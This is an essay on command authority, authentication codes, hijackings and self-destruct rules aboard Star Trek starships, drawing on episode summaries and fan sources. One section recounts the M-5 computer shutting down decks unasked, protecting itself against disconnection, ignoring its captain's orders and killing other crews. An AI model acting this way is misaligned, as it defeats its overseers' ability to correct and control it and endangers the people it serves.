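# Command Authority, Authorization Codes and Hijacking of Star Trek Ship Computers

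## How a Star Trek ship's computer decides whose orders count

*Star Trek* is an American science fiction franchise, created by Gene Roddenberry, that began as a television series in 1966. Most of its stories follow the crew of a starship, a large spacecraft that explores, carries diplomats and sometimes fights for the United Federation of Planets, an alliance of many worlds. A service called Starfleet operates these ships, and the most famous are named Enterprise. Captain James Kirk commands one in the original series (1966–1969). Captain Jean-Luc Picard commands a much bigger one, the Enterprise-D, in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), set about 78 years after Kirk's voyages.

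A starship's central computer runs its systems and answers spoken orders. Voice control is convenient but risky, because anyone on board can speak to the computer. Some orders only call a lift or play music. Others, called command functions, steer the ship, arm its weapons, lock the crew out of the controls or destroy the vessel. Starfleet reserves these for authorized officers, but in many episodes someone else gains control of them, such as an impostor with a forged voice, an officer who has turned against the captain or an invader on the bridge.

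### What the computer runs, and how people talk to it

*Writer/Director's Guide* (Roddenberry, 1987), the producers' manual for people writing scripts for *The Next Generation*, describes what the ship's computer does. Once the crew has picked a destination, sensors and computers guide every detail of the voyage and start countermeasures against routine emergencies before a human could help. The computer works the navigational shields, which are force fields that sweep debris out of the ship's path. It also routes the lifts, connects calls, monitors the logs and tracks all 1,012 people aboard through the communicator badges on their uniforms. One console on the bridge has simple manual controls in case the main computer fails.

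Crew members talk to the computer in ordinary English. Roddenberry proposed a few opening phrases, such as "Show me" to put something on a screen and "Tell me" to get a spoken answer, but the computer was meant to understand requests phrased in other ways. An officer could also say "Computer" and begin a conversation.

The ship's computer has very little personality. Roddenberry asked for a pleasant, unemotional female voice. The actress Majel Barrett provides it on screen, and Earl Green credits her in his cast list for a sixth-season episode. The guide allows for long, articulate conversations in which the computer behaves as though it were sentient, but the guide's sample exchanges are much drier. When asked how long the trip to Earth will take, the computer gives a number of days and adds "sir".

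According to the guide, any console on the ship can do any job, so sitting in the captain's chair or standing at the weapons station does not prove a person's authority. Access depends on each person's individual clearance. The computer recognizes voices instantly and politely declines requests from people without the necessary clearance. It also takes account of who else is listening. If a cleared officer asks for restricted information while an uncleared person is in the room, the computer points this out and withholds the information until that person leaves or receives authorization.

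Roddenberry's passage on restricted access covers only information. It includes no spoken codes and no rule for orders that steer, arm or destroy the ship, so the scriptwriters had to work out both themselves.

### Four questions about one order

Suppose the Enterprise-D is facing a hostile ship, and a voice on the bridge tells the computer to lower the shields. The speaker gives the name of William Riker, the first officer and Picard's second in command.

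Giving a name is identification, or saying who you are. An impostor can do it as easily as Riker can.

Authentication is proving that you are who you say you are. The computer might compare the speaker's voice with a stored recording of Riker's, or require a secret that only Riker should know. If the proof fails, the computer should reject the order.

The next step is authorization, which determines what a person may do once their identity is proven. Riker may lower the shields, but a visiting botanist may not, even if the botanist's identity is certain.

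The last check is legitimacy, or whether the order is rightful. Riker might really be the one ordering the shields down, with the clearance to do it, but have decided to hand the ship to the enemy. Or he might be giving the order because someone just out of the computer's view is holding a phaser to a colleague's head. In both cases his name, proof and permission are valid, but the shields should stay up. An attacker who already has legitimate access, like Riker in the first case, is an insider, and none of the first three checks can stop one.

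On Picard's ship, mostly people rather than the computer decide whether a captain is fit to command. Roddenberry gave the chief medical officer the authority to relieve a captain of duty, which otherwise requires a full court martial. A captain who has lost his mind would still have the right voice and clearance, so a doctor has to recognize that something is wrong with him.

### Something you know, something you have, something you are

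Security engineers sort proofs of identity into three kinds, and *Star Trek* uses all of them: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a key or badge; and something you are, such as a fingerprint.

The best-known check is the spoken command authorization code, a short phrase, usually a name with Greek letters and digits, that unlocks a command function. Officers say the code aloud, often on a crowded bridge, so others can overhear it, but a captain can replace it once it leaks. Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia of the franchise, describes an example from the *Deep Space Nine* episode "Second Skin" (1994). The exiled spy Elim Garak persuades a patrol from his home world to let him pass by reciting a valid clearance phrase that he once overheard and has no right to use.

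Objects are a less common way to establish authority. One answer on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange mentions programmed rods, small data sticks that give a level of clearance to whoever inserts them into a slot in the computer. The communicator badge arguably counts too, because a computer that tracks people by their badges only tracks the badges.

The third kind includes palm prints, retinal scans and, most importantly, the voiceprint, the measured pattern of a voice, which a computer can use to recognize the speaker. It suits a machine that takes spoken orders, because the order itself can identify the speaker, and an officer can't forget it. But a voice match is a matter of degree, unlike a code, which is either right or wrong. In "The Conscience of the King" (1966), according to Memory Alpha's summary, Kirk suspects that an actor is a mass murderer in hiding, and a voice comparison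 comes out close, but Kirk won't convict him on that basis. A computer guarding the weapons has to set a threshold for how close a match must be, and any threshold will let in some impostors or keep out some real officers.

A voice can also be copied. In the *Deep Space Nine* episode "Tribunal" (1994), an enemy agent records the engineer Miles O'Brien, builds a false voiceprint from the recording, and uses it to open a weapons locker. According to Memory Alpha, systems with good software can detect an imitated voice. Unlike a leaked authorization code, though, a copied voice can't be replaced.

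The natural remedy is to require two kinds of proof at once, and fans often assume that the computer does. According to one Stack Exchange answer, the computer normally requires a correct code and a matching voice, though codes sometimes work with no voice at all. According to another, the code confirms that a speaker is entitled to what he is asking for, and the computer relies mainly on hidden biometric checks. Both readings are plausible, but the scripts never state the rule.

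A joke in the 2009 film *Star Trek* counts against the second reading. The Russian navigator Pavel Chekov gives the right code for a ship-wide announcement, but the computer rejects it because of his accent, even though a computer that recognized its crew by voice should have recognized him.

### The shape of a code

The format of the codes changes over the years. In 2365, when the second season of *The Next Generation* is set, the codes in Memory Alpha's list are long and irregular, mixing digits, Greek letters, English letters and colours. From 2366 the encyclopedia calls the format standardized, with the user's name, one or two Greek letters, and some digits.

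| Year in the story | Episode | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2365 | "Unnatural Selection" | Omicron-Omicron-Alpha-Yellow-Daystar-2-7 |
| 2365 | "The Measure of a Man" | Theta-Alpha-2-7-3-7-Blue |
| 2366 | "Tin Man" | La Forge-Theta-2-9-9-7 |
| 2367 | "Data's Day" | Kappa-Alpha-4-6-0-1-7-0-4 |
| 2369 | "Chain of Command, Part I" | Picard-Delta-5 |
| 2369 | "Chain of Command, Part II" | Jellico-Alpha-3-1 |
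| 2374 | "The Omega Directive" (*Voyager*) | Janeway-1-1-5-3-Red, clearance level 10 |
| 2401 | "Seventeen Seconds" (*Picard*) | Shaw-12-11-Bravo-Delta |

The later form of code combines several steps in one phrase. In "Picard-Delta-5", the name identifies the speaker, and "Delta-5" is the secret that authenticates him. The speaker's voice may add a second proof. The code doesn't have to contain the authorization, because the computer can look up what Picard is allowed to do once it has authenticated him.

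The codes are only loosely standardized, as the table shows. The 2367 code has no name in it. The code used by Voyager's captain adds a colour and a clearance level. Captain Shaw's code, in 2401, uses the radio alphabet instead of Greek letters. The android officer Data recites a string of 52 characters in "Brothers" (1990), and codes for self-destruct sequences follow their own patterns.

The encyclopedia's claim that Starfleet changes its codes regularly is even less well supported. Its own list shows the engineer Geordi La Forge using Theta-2-9-9-7 in both 2366 and 2367. Captain Janeway of Voyager uses Pi-1-1-0 in 2372, a different code in 2373, and Pi-1-1-0 again in 2374. Each officer may keep several codes for different purposes, but more likely a writer reused a code from an old script.

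### Rank, and how a ship changes hands

A code proves who is speaking, but what that person may order depends on rank and post. The writers borrowed this arrangement from the US Navy. In *A Tall Ship and A Star to Steer Her By*, the naval historian Fahey (2023) notes that the ranks on Kirk's ship mirror the Navy's and that Kirk has the duties and authorities of a Navy captain. Several of the original makers, including Roddenberry and his associate producer Robert Justman, had served in the military during the Second World War. For the later series, Roddenberry toned down the military manner by calling Starfleet a scientific and diplomatic body and banning saluting, but he kept the ranks.

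Orders pass down the chain of command from Starfleet Command to admirals, the captain, the first officer, and then everyone else. A captain far from home has wide discretion, and Starfleet overrules a captain's judgment only in matters of the highest importance. Rank doesn't settle everything, because someone has to be in charge at night. Tor.com's *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* (2013) recaps "Thine Own Self" (1994), in which the ship's doctor commands the night shift because Data, who usually does, is away on a mission.

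Breaking the chain of command is mutiny. Memory Alpha's *Chain of command* cites "Battle at the Binary Stars" (2017), an episode of *Discovery* in which Commander Michael Burnham incapacitates her captain and tries to order a first strike on an alien vessel. Despite her rank, Burnham's order has no authority because she took command by incapacitating her captain, who has her arrested.

"Chain of Command, Part I", which aired in December 1992, gives the fullest picture of the normal case, in which command passes openly from one captain to another. According to Memory Alpha's plot summary, Vice Admiral Nechayev comes aboard the Enterprise-D and tells Picard that she is relieving him. Starfleet wants him for a secret mission and wants Captain Edward Jellico, who has negotiated with the hostile Cardassians before, to run the ship. Nechayev briefs the senior officers and sets the change for 1300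 hours.

The ceremony takes place in the ship's lounge, with both captains in dress uniform and the crew looking on. According to a recap in the online magazine Reactor, Picard reads his orders and transfers the command codes to Jellico, who then formally relieves him.

Reading the orders aloud shows the crew that the change is legitimate, because it comes from an admiral and not from Jellico. The instruction to the computer then transfers authorization to command the ship from Picard to Jellico. "Transferring the codes" is a loose description of this, since Picard's code begins with his name and would be no use to Jellico, who has his own code in Part II. Picard can presumably still prove his identity, but doing so no longer gives him command.

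The computer takes this instruction from the sitting captain, which works because Picard cooperates. If he had refused, Nechayev would have needed another way to transfer the permissions, and the episode doesn't show one. One Stack Exchange contributor offers a sensible guess that the ranking officers could jointly disable a rogue captain's codes and record the decision in the log.

The crew takes longer to accept Jellico's command than the computer does to register it. Jellico immediately orders a new four-shift rota, but the department heads object and Riker doesn't put it in place. Angry Staff Officer's *Get it Done*, a military blog essay on the episode, points out that the ceremony captures none of the trouble between a new commander and an old crew. By Part II, according to TrekToday, Riker is furious that Jellico won't risk rescuing the captured Picard, and Jellico relieves him of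 duty. Jellico's command is legitimate throughout, even though many of his officers think he is wrong.

### How much weight the episodes can bear

Writers produced these scripts quickly, in large numbers, and for drama. IMDb's *Chain of Command, Part I* credits one writer with the teleplay and another with the story, and also lists two story editors, a staff writer and the producers. An archive of the writer Ronald D. Moore's papers, USC's *Box 54*, holds a "final" draft of one 1989 episode and a "revised final" draft from four days later. Money also affects plots. Memory Alpha reports that "Chain of Command" was planned as a single episode until the producer Michael Piller suggested splitting it in two, mainly because the show was over budget.

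The writers' guide doesn't settle the rules either. In the copy hosted on a hobby website, one passage gives the range of the transporter, which beams people to and from planets, as 16,000 kilometres (10,000 miles), and another gives it as 10,000 kilometres (16,000 miles). The guide describes Deanna Troi, the ship's counselor, as a trained bridge officer, but seven years later, in "Thine Own Self", she considers taking the bridge officer's exam. So a rule about codes in one episode is weak evidence about the next, and it makes little sense to reconstruct a single Starfleet security policy and then fault characters for breaking it.

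An episode is better evidence of how one particular check can fail, because the plot usually depends on the failure and the writer had to work it out. Together, the episodes also show what writers expected an audience to accept. Roddenberry told his writers to test this by asking whether a viewer would believe the same scene on the bridge of the battleship Missouri. He also told them not to create danger by having the ship's technology break down, since it was "tried and proven". The hijacking stories mostly follow the letter of that rule, because the computer works as designed but obeys the wrong person.

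## 1966 to 1982: orders by rank, forged orders and the first remote override

Captain Kirk and his officers seldom have to prove who they are. Memory Alpha's list of spoken authorization codes has no entry from the original series or from the animated series that followed it in 1973. A 1969 episode of the original series does, however, use codes to start the ship's self-destruct sequence. Ordinarily, whether an order counts depends on the officer's rank and post.

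Command can change hands just as casually, without a ceremony like the one in which Picard hands his ship to Jellico. Tor.com's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2017) recaps the film *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* (1982), in which Spock, Kirk's first officer in the television series, commands the Enterprise with a crew of cadets. Kirk, by now an admiral, is willing to be a passenger. When an emergency comes up, Spock insists that Kirk take over, and Kirk goes to the bridge and orders a new course.

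Giving orders by rank works as long as the people on the bridge can see who is speaking. An order sent by radio or on tape is much easier to fake.

### Spock steals the Enterprise

In "The Menagerie", a two-part episode from November 1966, Spock steals the Enterprise to take his former captain, Christopher Pike, to the planet Talos IV. Pike is paralysed after an accident and can only signal yes or no. The planet's inhabitants can create illusions so convincing that he could live as if he were healthy. Starfleet has quarantined the planet, and going there carries the death penalty.

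Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series* (2015), a recap by the critic Keith DeCandido, and *The Menagerie (Part 1)*, from the fan-written Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki, together describe the theft step by step.

1. Spock reports a message from Pike that diverts the Enterprise to a base called Starbase 11. Pike can't have sent it, and the base has no record of any such message.
2. At the base, Spock enters the computer room, knocks out the technician and loads tapes that hold samples of Kirk's voice.
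3. He sends the Enterprise new orders that appear to come from the base's operations office. The mission is top secret, the destination is scrambled, and the ship's computer will do the steering. Lieutenant Hansen, who has charge of the bridge, must not discuss the mission with the crew or the base.
4. He uses Kirk's voice to confirm the orders and, according to TV Tropes, to put himself in charge.
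5. A fake medical emergency brings the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, back aboard. Spock brings Pike up too, and the Enterprise leaves without its captain.
6. McCoy knows there is nothing wrong with Kirk, so Spock plays him a recording in which Kirk tells him to follow Spock's orders.

As an insider, Spock knows what a secret order looks like and who will be on the bridge to receive it. His fraud depends more on secrecy than on the tapes. Hansen could expose it with one call to the base, but the forged order forbids that call. Fraudsters who pose as a company's chief executive use the same trick when they ask a clerk to make an urgent payment and tell nobody.

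Commodore Mendez, the base commander, has his computer chief search the records, and the chief correctly tells him that nobody could have sent a message from the base unnoticed. That leaves Spock as the obvious suspect, but his reputation gives him the time he needs. Kirk can't see why Spock would lie, since Kirk would have granted him leave to visit Pike if he had asked, and McCoy refuses to believe that Spock is capable of lying.

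A forged recording differs from an impression of someone's voice because the sounds on the tape really are Kirk's, so a computer that compared them with his stored voiceprint would find a match. Spock has samples to work with rather than one finished speech, so he can also arrange them into orders that Kirk never gave. But a recording can't answer a question its maker didn't expect. If McCoy had asked the recorded Kirk what they talked about an hour earlier, the tape would have just played on. Engineers build the same test into voice checks by having the system choose a new phrase and ask the speaker to repeat it. That stops a tape, but it wouldn't stop the android Data, who imitates Picard live in *The Next Generation*.

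Kirk and Mendez chase the ship in a shuttlecraft until they have too little fuel to turn back. Spock has the computer stop the ship and take the shuttle in tow, puts Hansen in command, and surrenders to McCoy for mutiny. When Kirk comes aboard, Hansen immediately returns command to him. With Spock under arrest and Kirk on the bridge, the hijacking appears to be over.

Spock used Kirk's forged authority to lock the helm under computer control, and the computer can't release it until the ship reaches Talos IV, even when Kirk orders it to. Chief engineer Montgomery Scott tries to break the computer's control by other means and fails. Mendez orders Spock to restore manual control, but Spock refuses.

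This is a serious design flaw. A captain should be able to undo any setting that a subordinate made in the captain's name. Otherwise, one forged order overrides every genuine order that follows it. The computer also accepts the destination, although Starfleet forbids any ship to go there.

Kirk never regains control himself. When the ship reaches Talos IV, the Talosians reveal that the Mendez who came aboard was an illusion and that the court martial was meant to distract Kirk from freeing the helm too soon. He could therefore probably have broken the lock, given time. Starbase 11 then waives the ban on visiting Talos IV for Pike's sake.

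DeCandido at Reactor is scathing about this ending, in which Spock faces no consequences for forging orders, assaulting two men, impersonating his captain and stealing a starship. DeCandido also thinks Spock should simply have asked Kirk for help, as Kirk tells him at the end.

The plot is odd for a practical reason. According to the official website's *Revisiting 'The Menagerie'* (2023), the studio and the network had put a lot of money into an earlier pilot episode, and Roddenberry wanted to use the footage. The characters spend much of the two episodes watching it on a screen, which is only possible if nobody can turn the ship around. The lockout lasts as long as the footage does, so it is poor evidence of how Starfleet meant its computers to work. The forgery is better evidence, since each step has to look plausible to the crew and the viewer.

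### A log that three people could change

"Court Martial", which aired on February 2, 1967, is about the computer's records rather than control of the ship. According to Tor.com's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2009), the Enterprise has come through a dangerous ion storm, and Kirk has had to jettison a pod with the records officer, Benjamin Finney, inside. Kirk gives a sworn account to the commodore in charge of the starbase, but Spock then delivers an extract from the ship's log that contradicts it.

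Kirk swears that he waited until the danger justified releasing the pod. But the recording, as TrekCore describes it, shows him pressing the release switch while the ship is still at yellow alert, the lower of its two alarm levels. The commodore accuses Kirk of perjury and sends him for trial over Finney's death.

The court trusts the log because a computer has no motive to lie. This is reasonable, but the log is only as reliable as the people who store it and those who have permission to edit it.

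Spock finds the flaw by playing chess against the computer. He taught it the game himself, so he expects to do no better than a draw. While Kirk is on trial, Spock plays it several times and wins every game, which he tells McCoy means somebody has tampered with its programming. According to Tor.com's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), only three people aboard, Kirk, Spock and Finney, could have done that and also altered a visual record.

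Kirk is very unlikely to have changed the log to convict himself, and Spock reported the tampering. That leaves Finney, who could only have altered the record of his own death if he is alive.

Spock's reasoning is neat, but it relies too heavily on the chess games. His wins show only that something in the computer isn't as he left it, not that anyone altered the log. His expectation of a draw is shaky too, because a program can play better or worse than the person who taught it. Still, he is right to test a suspect machine on a task where he already knows what a healthy one would do. The result gives him a reason to doubt the log that doesn't depend on Kirk's word.

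Kirk's lawyer, Samuel Cogley, then asks the court to move to the Enterprise, because Kirk has had no chance to confront the main witness against him, the ship's computer. Aboard ship, Cogley points out a second bad assumption. After the storm Kirk ordered a search for Finney, in case he had left the pod and was lying injured. The search assumed that Finney wanted to be found, but he has been hiding on the ship all along. Most of the crew leaves the ship, and those who remain find him by listening for an extra heartbeat.

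Finney could alter the log without breaking into anything, because editing records was his job. A modern organization would try to prevent this by keeping a second copy of the log where the records officer can't reach it, so that anyone could compare the two. The Enterprise seems to keep only one copy and to let three people change it.

### An order the computer can never finish

In "Wolf in the Fold" (1967), the intruder takes over the computer from inside. Scott is the suspect in a series of murders on the planet Argelius II, where the crew is on leave. The hearing moves to the Enterprise so that the computer can check the testimony. According to Reactor, the computer confirms that Scott doesn't remember the first two killings, but reports that his recent concussion isn't enough to explain the memory loss.

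The killer is a bodiless alien that feeds on fear and has been living in a local official named Hengist. Once the crew exposes it, it leaves Hengist's body and enters the ship's computer. No identity check could have stopped it, because it never gives the computer a name, voice or code.

According to Great Books Guy (2022), Kirk's crew works fast to override the alien's control by hand, since some of the ship's systems have manual controls. Meanwhile, Spock gives the computer a top-priority order to calculate pi to its last digit.

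Pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it. Its decimals go on forever without settling into a repeating pattern, so a program told to compute pi to the last digit will never stop. Because Spock has given the job top priority, it takes capacity away from everything else the computer is doing and crowds out the alien. The alien flees into one body after another and ends up back in Hengist, and the crew beams him into space.

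Many numbers would work for the trick, though Inverse (2018) credits it to the uniqueness of pi. One third, or 0.333..., has no last digit either, but a computer could easily spot the pattern and stop. Pi works better dramatically because the next digit always takes more calculation.

More importantly, Inverse explains that the alien still has to follow the computer's rules. It can use the computer to threaten the crew, but it can't stop it from accepting a senior officer's order. The plot is least like a real attack here, because an intruder with full control of a real computer would normally change the rules, starting with whose orders it accepts, and Spock's command would have no effect.

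The tactic also works only if the computer is badly designed. A well-designed one would detect that the task has no end, or limit the time it spends on any one job. If a single sentence can tie up the ship's main computer, anyone with enough rank could do so during a battle, even as a prank. Engineers call an attack that overwhelms a system with work a denial of service, and here the defenders use it.

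### The M-5 keeps the controls

In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), Starfleet itself, not an impostor or intruder, puts an experimental computer, the M-5, aboard the Enterprise to test whether it can run a starship with hardly any crew. The M-5's designer, Richard Daystrom, comes along to supervise.

According to Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer*, Kirk at first lets the M-5 make a few simple course corrections while the helmsman and navigator watch closely. Daystrom resents this caution and insists that the test requires letting the machine act freely. Spock agrees, and Kirk relents for the approach to the next planet. The M-5's survey of the planet matches Spock's, which seems to justify the decision.

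The M-5 then chooses who should go down to the surface, leaving out Kirk and McCoy as "non-essential personnel", according to *The Ultimate Computer (episode)*, a copy of an encyclopedia summary. Around the same time, Scott notices that two decks have lost power and environmental controls and traces the shutdown to the M-5. Daystrom explains that those decks hold unused crew quarters. When Spock observes that the M-5 is drawing more power than before, Daystrom replies that it needs more.

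Daystrom's explanations for what the M-5 does are each plausible by themselves. Turning off the heating in an empty corridor is sensible, for example, but the M-5 did it without asking, and Daystrom is judging whether a machine he built has gone wrong. Kirk objects that a machine can process information but can't make value judgments, but he is outnumbered and the test is going well.

By the time Kirk wants the ship back, the M-5 has protected itself against disconnection. During a war game, it fires on other Starfleet ships at full power and kills people. It no longer treats Kirk's orders as binding, even though his identity and rank are not in doubt.

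Kirk defeats the M-5 by arguing with it. Daystrom modelled the computer's thinking on his own mind, so it believes that murder is wrong and that a murderer deserves death. Kirk asks it what it has done to the crews of the other ships and what the penalty is. It accepts that it deserves death and shuts itself down.

Kirk has already defeated several dangerous computers by this point in the series, and viewers would have known the pattern. Kirk's argument is close to useless as a safety measure because it comes after the deaths and would fail against any machine that didn't share his view of murder or didn't apply the rule to itself. His first precaution, which limited the M-5 to small corrections under supervision, was much better. A mistake would have done little harm under that limit, but Kirk gave it up because the first results were good.

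A computer in "Assignment: Earth" (1968) resists its user more mildly. It serves a secret agent, rather than a starship, on his mission to interfere with an American rocket launch. According to *Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, the agent has the credentials he needs to control the computer, yet it balks at his spoken orders and tells him that it is "capable of analytical decisions". The scene is mostly a joke. Unlike the M-5, this computer questions its user without taking any control away from him.

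### The prefix code

*The Wrath of Khan* introduces a new way to take over a starship, by sending its computer an order from another ship. Khan Noonien Singh is a genetically engineered tyrant whom Kirk left on a remote planet fifteen years earlier. *This is Ceti Alpha Five!* (2023), by the security company Rapid7, retells the story as a case study. Two officers from the starship Reliant beam down to the planet, believing that nobody lives there. Khan puts parasites into them that make them obey him, and they help him capture the Reliant.

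Khan now has a genuine Starfleet ship, the Reliant. When he approaches the Enterprise and claims that his ship's communications are down, Kirk assumes that Starfleet officers are still running the Reliant. Saavik, a junior officer, starts to quote a regulation that calls for maximum precautions when a ship won't communicate, but Spock cuts her off. Kirk leaves the shields down, and Khan cripples the Enterprise in about thirty seconds.

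According to Shmoop's *Star Trek II*, Khan then calls Kirk to gloat before finishing his attack. Kirk offers to give himself up if Khan spares the crew. Khan agrees, if Kirk also hands over everything about the Genesis Device, which turns dead planets into living ones and would make a devastating weapon. Kirk pretends to accept and quietly asks Spock for the Reliant's prefix code.

While Kirk plays for time, his officers look up the code, 16309, in their own ship's database. The Enterprise transmits it with an order to lower shields, and the Reliant's computer lowers them. Kirk fires, and Khan has to retreat to make repairs.

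According to a card from a *Star Trek* trading card game, reproduced in CardGuide Wiki's *Prefix Code Transmission*, each starship has its own security code to prevent remote access to its vital systems, and anyone who knows the code can order the ship to lower its shields. The Reliant's computer evidently accepts orders by radio and uses the code to distinguish real orders from an enemy's.

Engineers call this kind of code a shared secret. The Reliant and the sender hold the same number, and a match proves that the sender belongs to the group that knows it. Kirk finds the code on an ordinary training cruise, so other Starfleet ships presumably carry it too, which makes the group large. The code therefore proves only that the sender has access to Starfleet's records, not that an admiral is calling or that Starfleet Command has approved the order.

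With a prefix code, Commodore Mendez could have stopped the stolen Enterprise remotely in "The Menagerie" instead of chasing it in a shuttle. But anyone who captures one ship also gets the codes of all the others. Khan has a Starfleet database, and if the Reliant's records are like the Enterprise's, he could have looked up Kirk's code and lowered the Enterprise's shields first. He has had the ship for only a short time and apparently doesn't know that the codes exist.

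The trick works mainly because Khan doesn't know about the code. Spock worries that Khan may have changed it. If Khan had done so when he took the ship, the number in Kirk's database would have been useless. After the attack Khan knows about the code, so Kirk can't count on using it again. Starfleet should treat every code that was aboard the Reliant as stolen and replace it, which means getting the new numbers to every ship, including those months from home.

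The code is also very short. Five digits allow 100,000 combinations, so an enemy trying one per second would get through them all in just under 28 hours, and on average would find the right one in half that time. At a thousand per second, the whole list would take 100 seconds. A computer could block this by ignoring further attempts after a few wrong numbers, but the film doesn't mention such a limit. Since the Enterprise sends the number itself, anyone listening in might be able to record and reuse it.

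Rapid7's article does not cover any of this. It praises Kirk's officers for staying calm on a wrecked bridge, thinking logically and even explaining to the trainees what they are doing. It compares Khan's demand for the Genesis files to ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, and describes the counterattack as hacking the hackers. On procedure, it criticizes the Reliant for having no quarantine for officers returning from an unknown planet, and Kirk for ignoring the rule about silent ships even though he had just received a distress call.

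Those criticisms are fair, and they explain how the Enterprise got into trouble. But Rapid7 sells products for detecting and responding to attacks, and the article ends by inviting readers to watch a demonstration, so it focuses on vigilance and quick reactions. Rapid7 has less reason to ask why a starship would lower its shields for anyone who sends the right five-digit code.

Some of the faults are easy to fix. The code could be longer. The Reliant could also send a new random number each time, which the other ship would have to combine with the code before replying, so an overheard reply couldn't be reused. Starfleet could keep the codes at headquarters, but Kirk would then have been too far away to get one.

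The harder problem is whether to let the people on the Reliant's bridge refuse a remote order. If they can, a hijacker will refuse it, but if they can't, a loyal crew can't stop an enemy who has stolen the list of codes.

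## 1969 to 2023: self-destruct sequences and how many officers must agree

A crew that can't retake its ship from a hijacker can still destroy it. According to Memory Alpha, Starfleet ships have a self-destruct system as a last resort, usually to keep the ship out of enemy hands. The scripts describe the system's rules in unusual detail because the officers have to say each step aloud.

### Kirk's sequence, code by code

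In "Let That Be Your Last Battlefield", which aired on January 10, 1969, the Enterprise picks up Lokai, a fugitive in a stolen shuttle, and then Bele, the policeman who has chased him for 50,000 years. According to *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, Kirk won't hand Lokai over without a hearing, so Bele takes control of the ship with his mind and turns it toward his home planet, Cheron. Scott can't regain control, and personal force fields protect both aliens from arrest.

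When Kirk threatens to destroy the ship, Bele thinks he is bluffing, so Kirk starts the self-destruct sequence on the bridge in front of him. The film *Star Trek III: The Search for Spock* (1984) repeats the sequence with a different group of officers.

| Step | Code | Speaker in 1969 | Speaker in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1A | Kirk | Kirk |
| 2 | 1-1A-2B | Spock | Scott |
| 3 | 1B-2B-3 | Scott | Chekov |
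| 4 | 0-0-0-Destruct-0 | Kirk | Kirk |

The officers identify themselves before giving their codes. In a clip from WavSource's *Season 3*, a collection of sound files, the computer tells Kirk that his "voice and code" are correct, so it checks both, at least for this command. After step 3 it says it is waiting for the final code, and Kirk's last phrase starts a 30-second countdown.

Even fans who have the episode on tape disagree about step 3. Holtz's *Star Trek TOS/TAS Lists of Lists* (1993) gives it as 1D-2D-3, while Hoffman's *One Trek Mind* column on the official website gives 1B-2B-3, as does Memory Alpha. B and D are easy to confuse by ear, which is why radio operators say "Bravo" and "Delta". Captain Shaw's code in 2401 uses both words.

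To cancel the sequence, the captain or the highest-ranking officer says "Code 1-2-3-Continuity" and orders the computer to abort. This works until five seconds remain. Kirk tells Bele that after that point "no command in the universe" can stop the computer.

The five-second limit strengthens Kirk's threat, though it looks reckless because it takes away his last chance to change his mind. Bele can hope that Kirk will cancel, but after the limit passes nothing Bele offers can save the ship, so he has to decide within 25 seconds. He gives in just in time, and Kirk cancels.

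The threat works because Bele needs the ship to take Lokai home, and because he has taken over the steering but not the computer. Later in the episode he burns out the navigation and self-destruct systems and takes the ship again, so Kirk can no longer threaten him.

### The same codes, seventeen years later

The codes are not well protected. Spock's begins with the whole of Kirk's, and Scott's reuses part of Spock's. Each code belongs to a step in the sequence rather than to a person, so Scott gives one code in 1969 and a different one in 1984. Everyone on the bridge, including Bele, hears all three codes.

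The codes are nevertheless the same in *The Search for Spock*, set seventeen years after the episode, according to TrekCore's *Episode Trivia*. The fan site DITL reports that Kirk tricks the Klingon commander Kruge into sending most of his crew to capture the Enterprise, which Kirk has already set to destroy itself. The countdown is now 60 seconds, and this time the ship explodes.

The 1984 sequence also shows that requiring several officers to agree does not ensure they have the authority to destroy the ship. Kirk and his friends have taken the Enterprise against orders, so none of them has any right to command it, but the computer accepts the self-destruct order because three officers give correct codes.

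In the comments on the *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* recap, reader Christopher L. Bennett argues that Starfleet should have replaced the codes as soon as Kirk had used them. Another reader, Mike Poteet, suggests that the computer relies mainly on the voices, so overheard codes don't matter much. But "The Menagerie" had already shown that a voice can be faked, when Spock took the ship using recordings of Kirk. Anyone who recorded the bridge in the 1969 episode would have the three voices and four codes on one tape, which would work for as long as Starfleet kept the codes.

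The final digit may matter as well. Memory Alpha cites a tie-in book, *Mr. Scott's Guide to the Enterprise*, in which ending the last code with 0 ejects the ship's antimatter fuel first and leaves a useless hulk. Ending it with 1 overloads the engines, which is safe only far from any planet. Holtz lists the book as non-canon, and it would be a bad design anyway, since one misheard digit could endanger the planet below.

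### What later ships require

In later series, the number of officers required, the proof they must give and the countdown vary from ship to ship. The table is based on Memory Alpha and uses the release years of the episodes and films.

| Ship | Officers needed | Proof | Countdown | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Enterprise (1969, 1984) | Captain and two senior officers | Voices, a code from each, then a final code | 30 seconds, later 60 | Captain or highest-ranking officer, until five seconds remain |
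| Enterprise-D (early 1988) | Captain and first officer | Palm prints and spoken agreement | Fixed at five minutes | The same two, with palm prints |
| Enterprise-D (late 1988) | Captain and first officer | Palm print and spoken agreement | Captain chooses | The same two, by voice |
| Defiant (1995) | Captain and first officer | Palm prints and spoken agreement | Captain chooses | The same two, by voice |
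| Voyager (1996) | Captain | Spoken authorization | Captain chooses, can be silent | Not stated |
| Enterprise-E (1996) | Captain and two senior officers | A code from each, then a final order | Captain chooses, can be silent | Not stated |
| Enterprise-E, "Omega" option (2002) | Captain | Voice and code | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stargazer (2022) | One admiral | A single code | Ten seconds | Anyone the computer obeys; no code needed |

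The Enterprise-D's self-destruct rules come from "11001001", in which the Bynars, aliens who depend on computers, hijack the ship. Picard and Riker put their hands on a console in the engine room, and the computer recognizes each of them by name and rank. Picard gives the order, the computer asks whether the first officer concurs, and Riker agrees. Holtz (1993) adds in *Star Trek TNG List of Lists* that officers can start the countdown in the engine room but can cancel it only on the bridge.

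Starting the countdown in the engine room makes sense if an enemy holds the bridge, but cancelling it is riskier. Picard and Riker must both reach the bridge within five minutes and put their hands on a console again. If a guard shoots Riker on the way, Picard can't save the ship alone. Kirk's ship needed three officers to start the countdown but only one to stop it. That is safer if the crew has made a mistake, but it also makes it easier for a hijacker to stop the countdown by threatening the captain.

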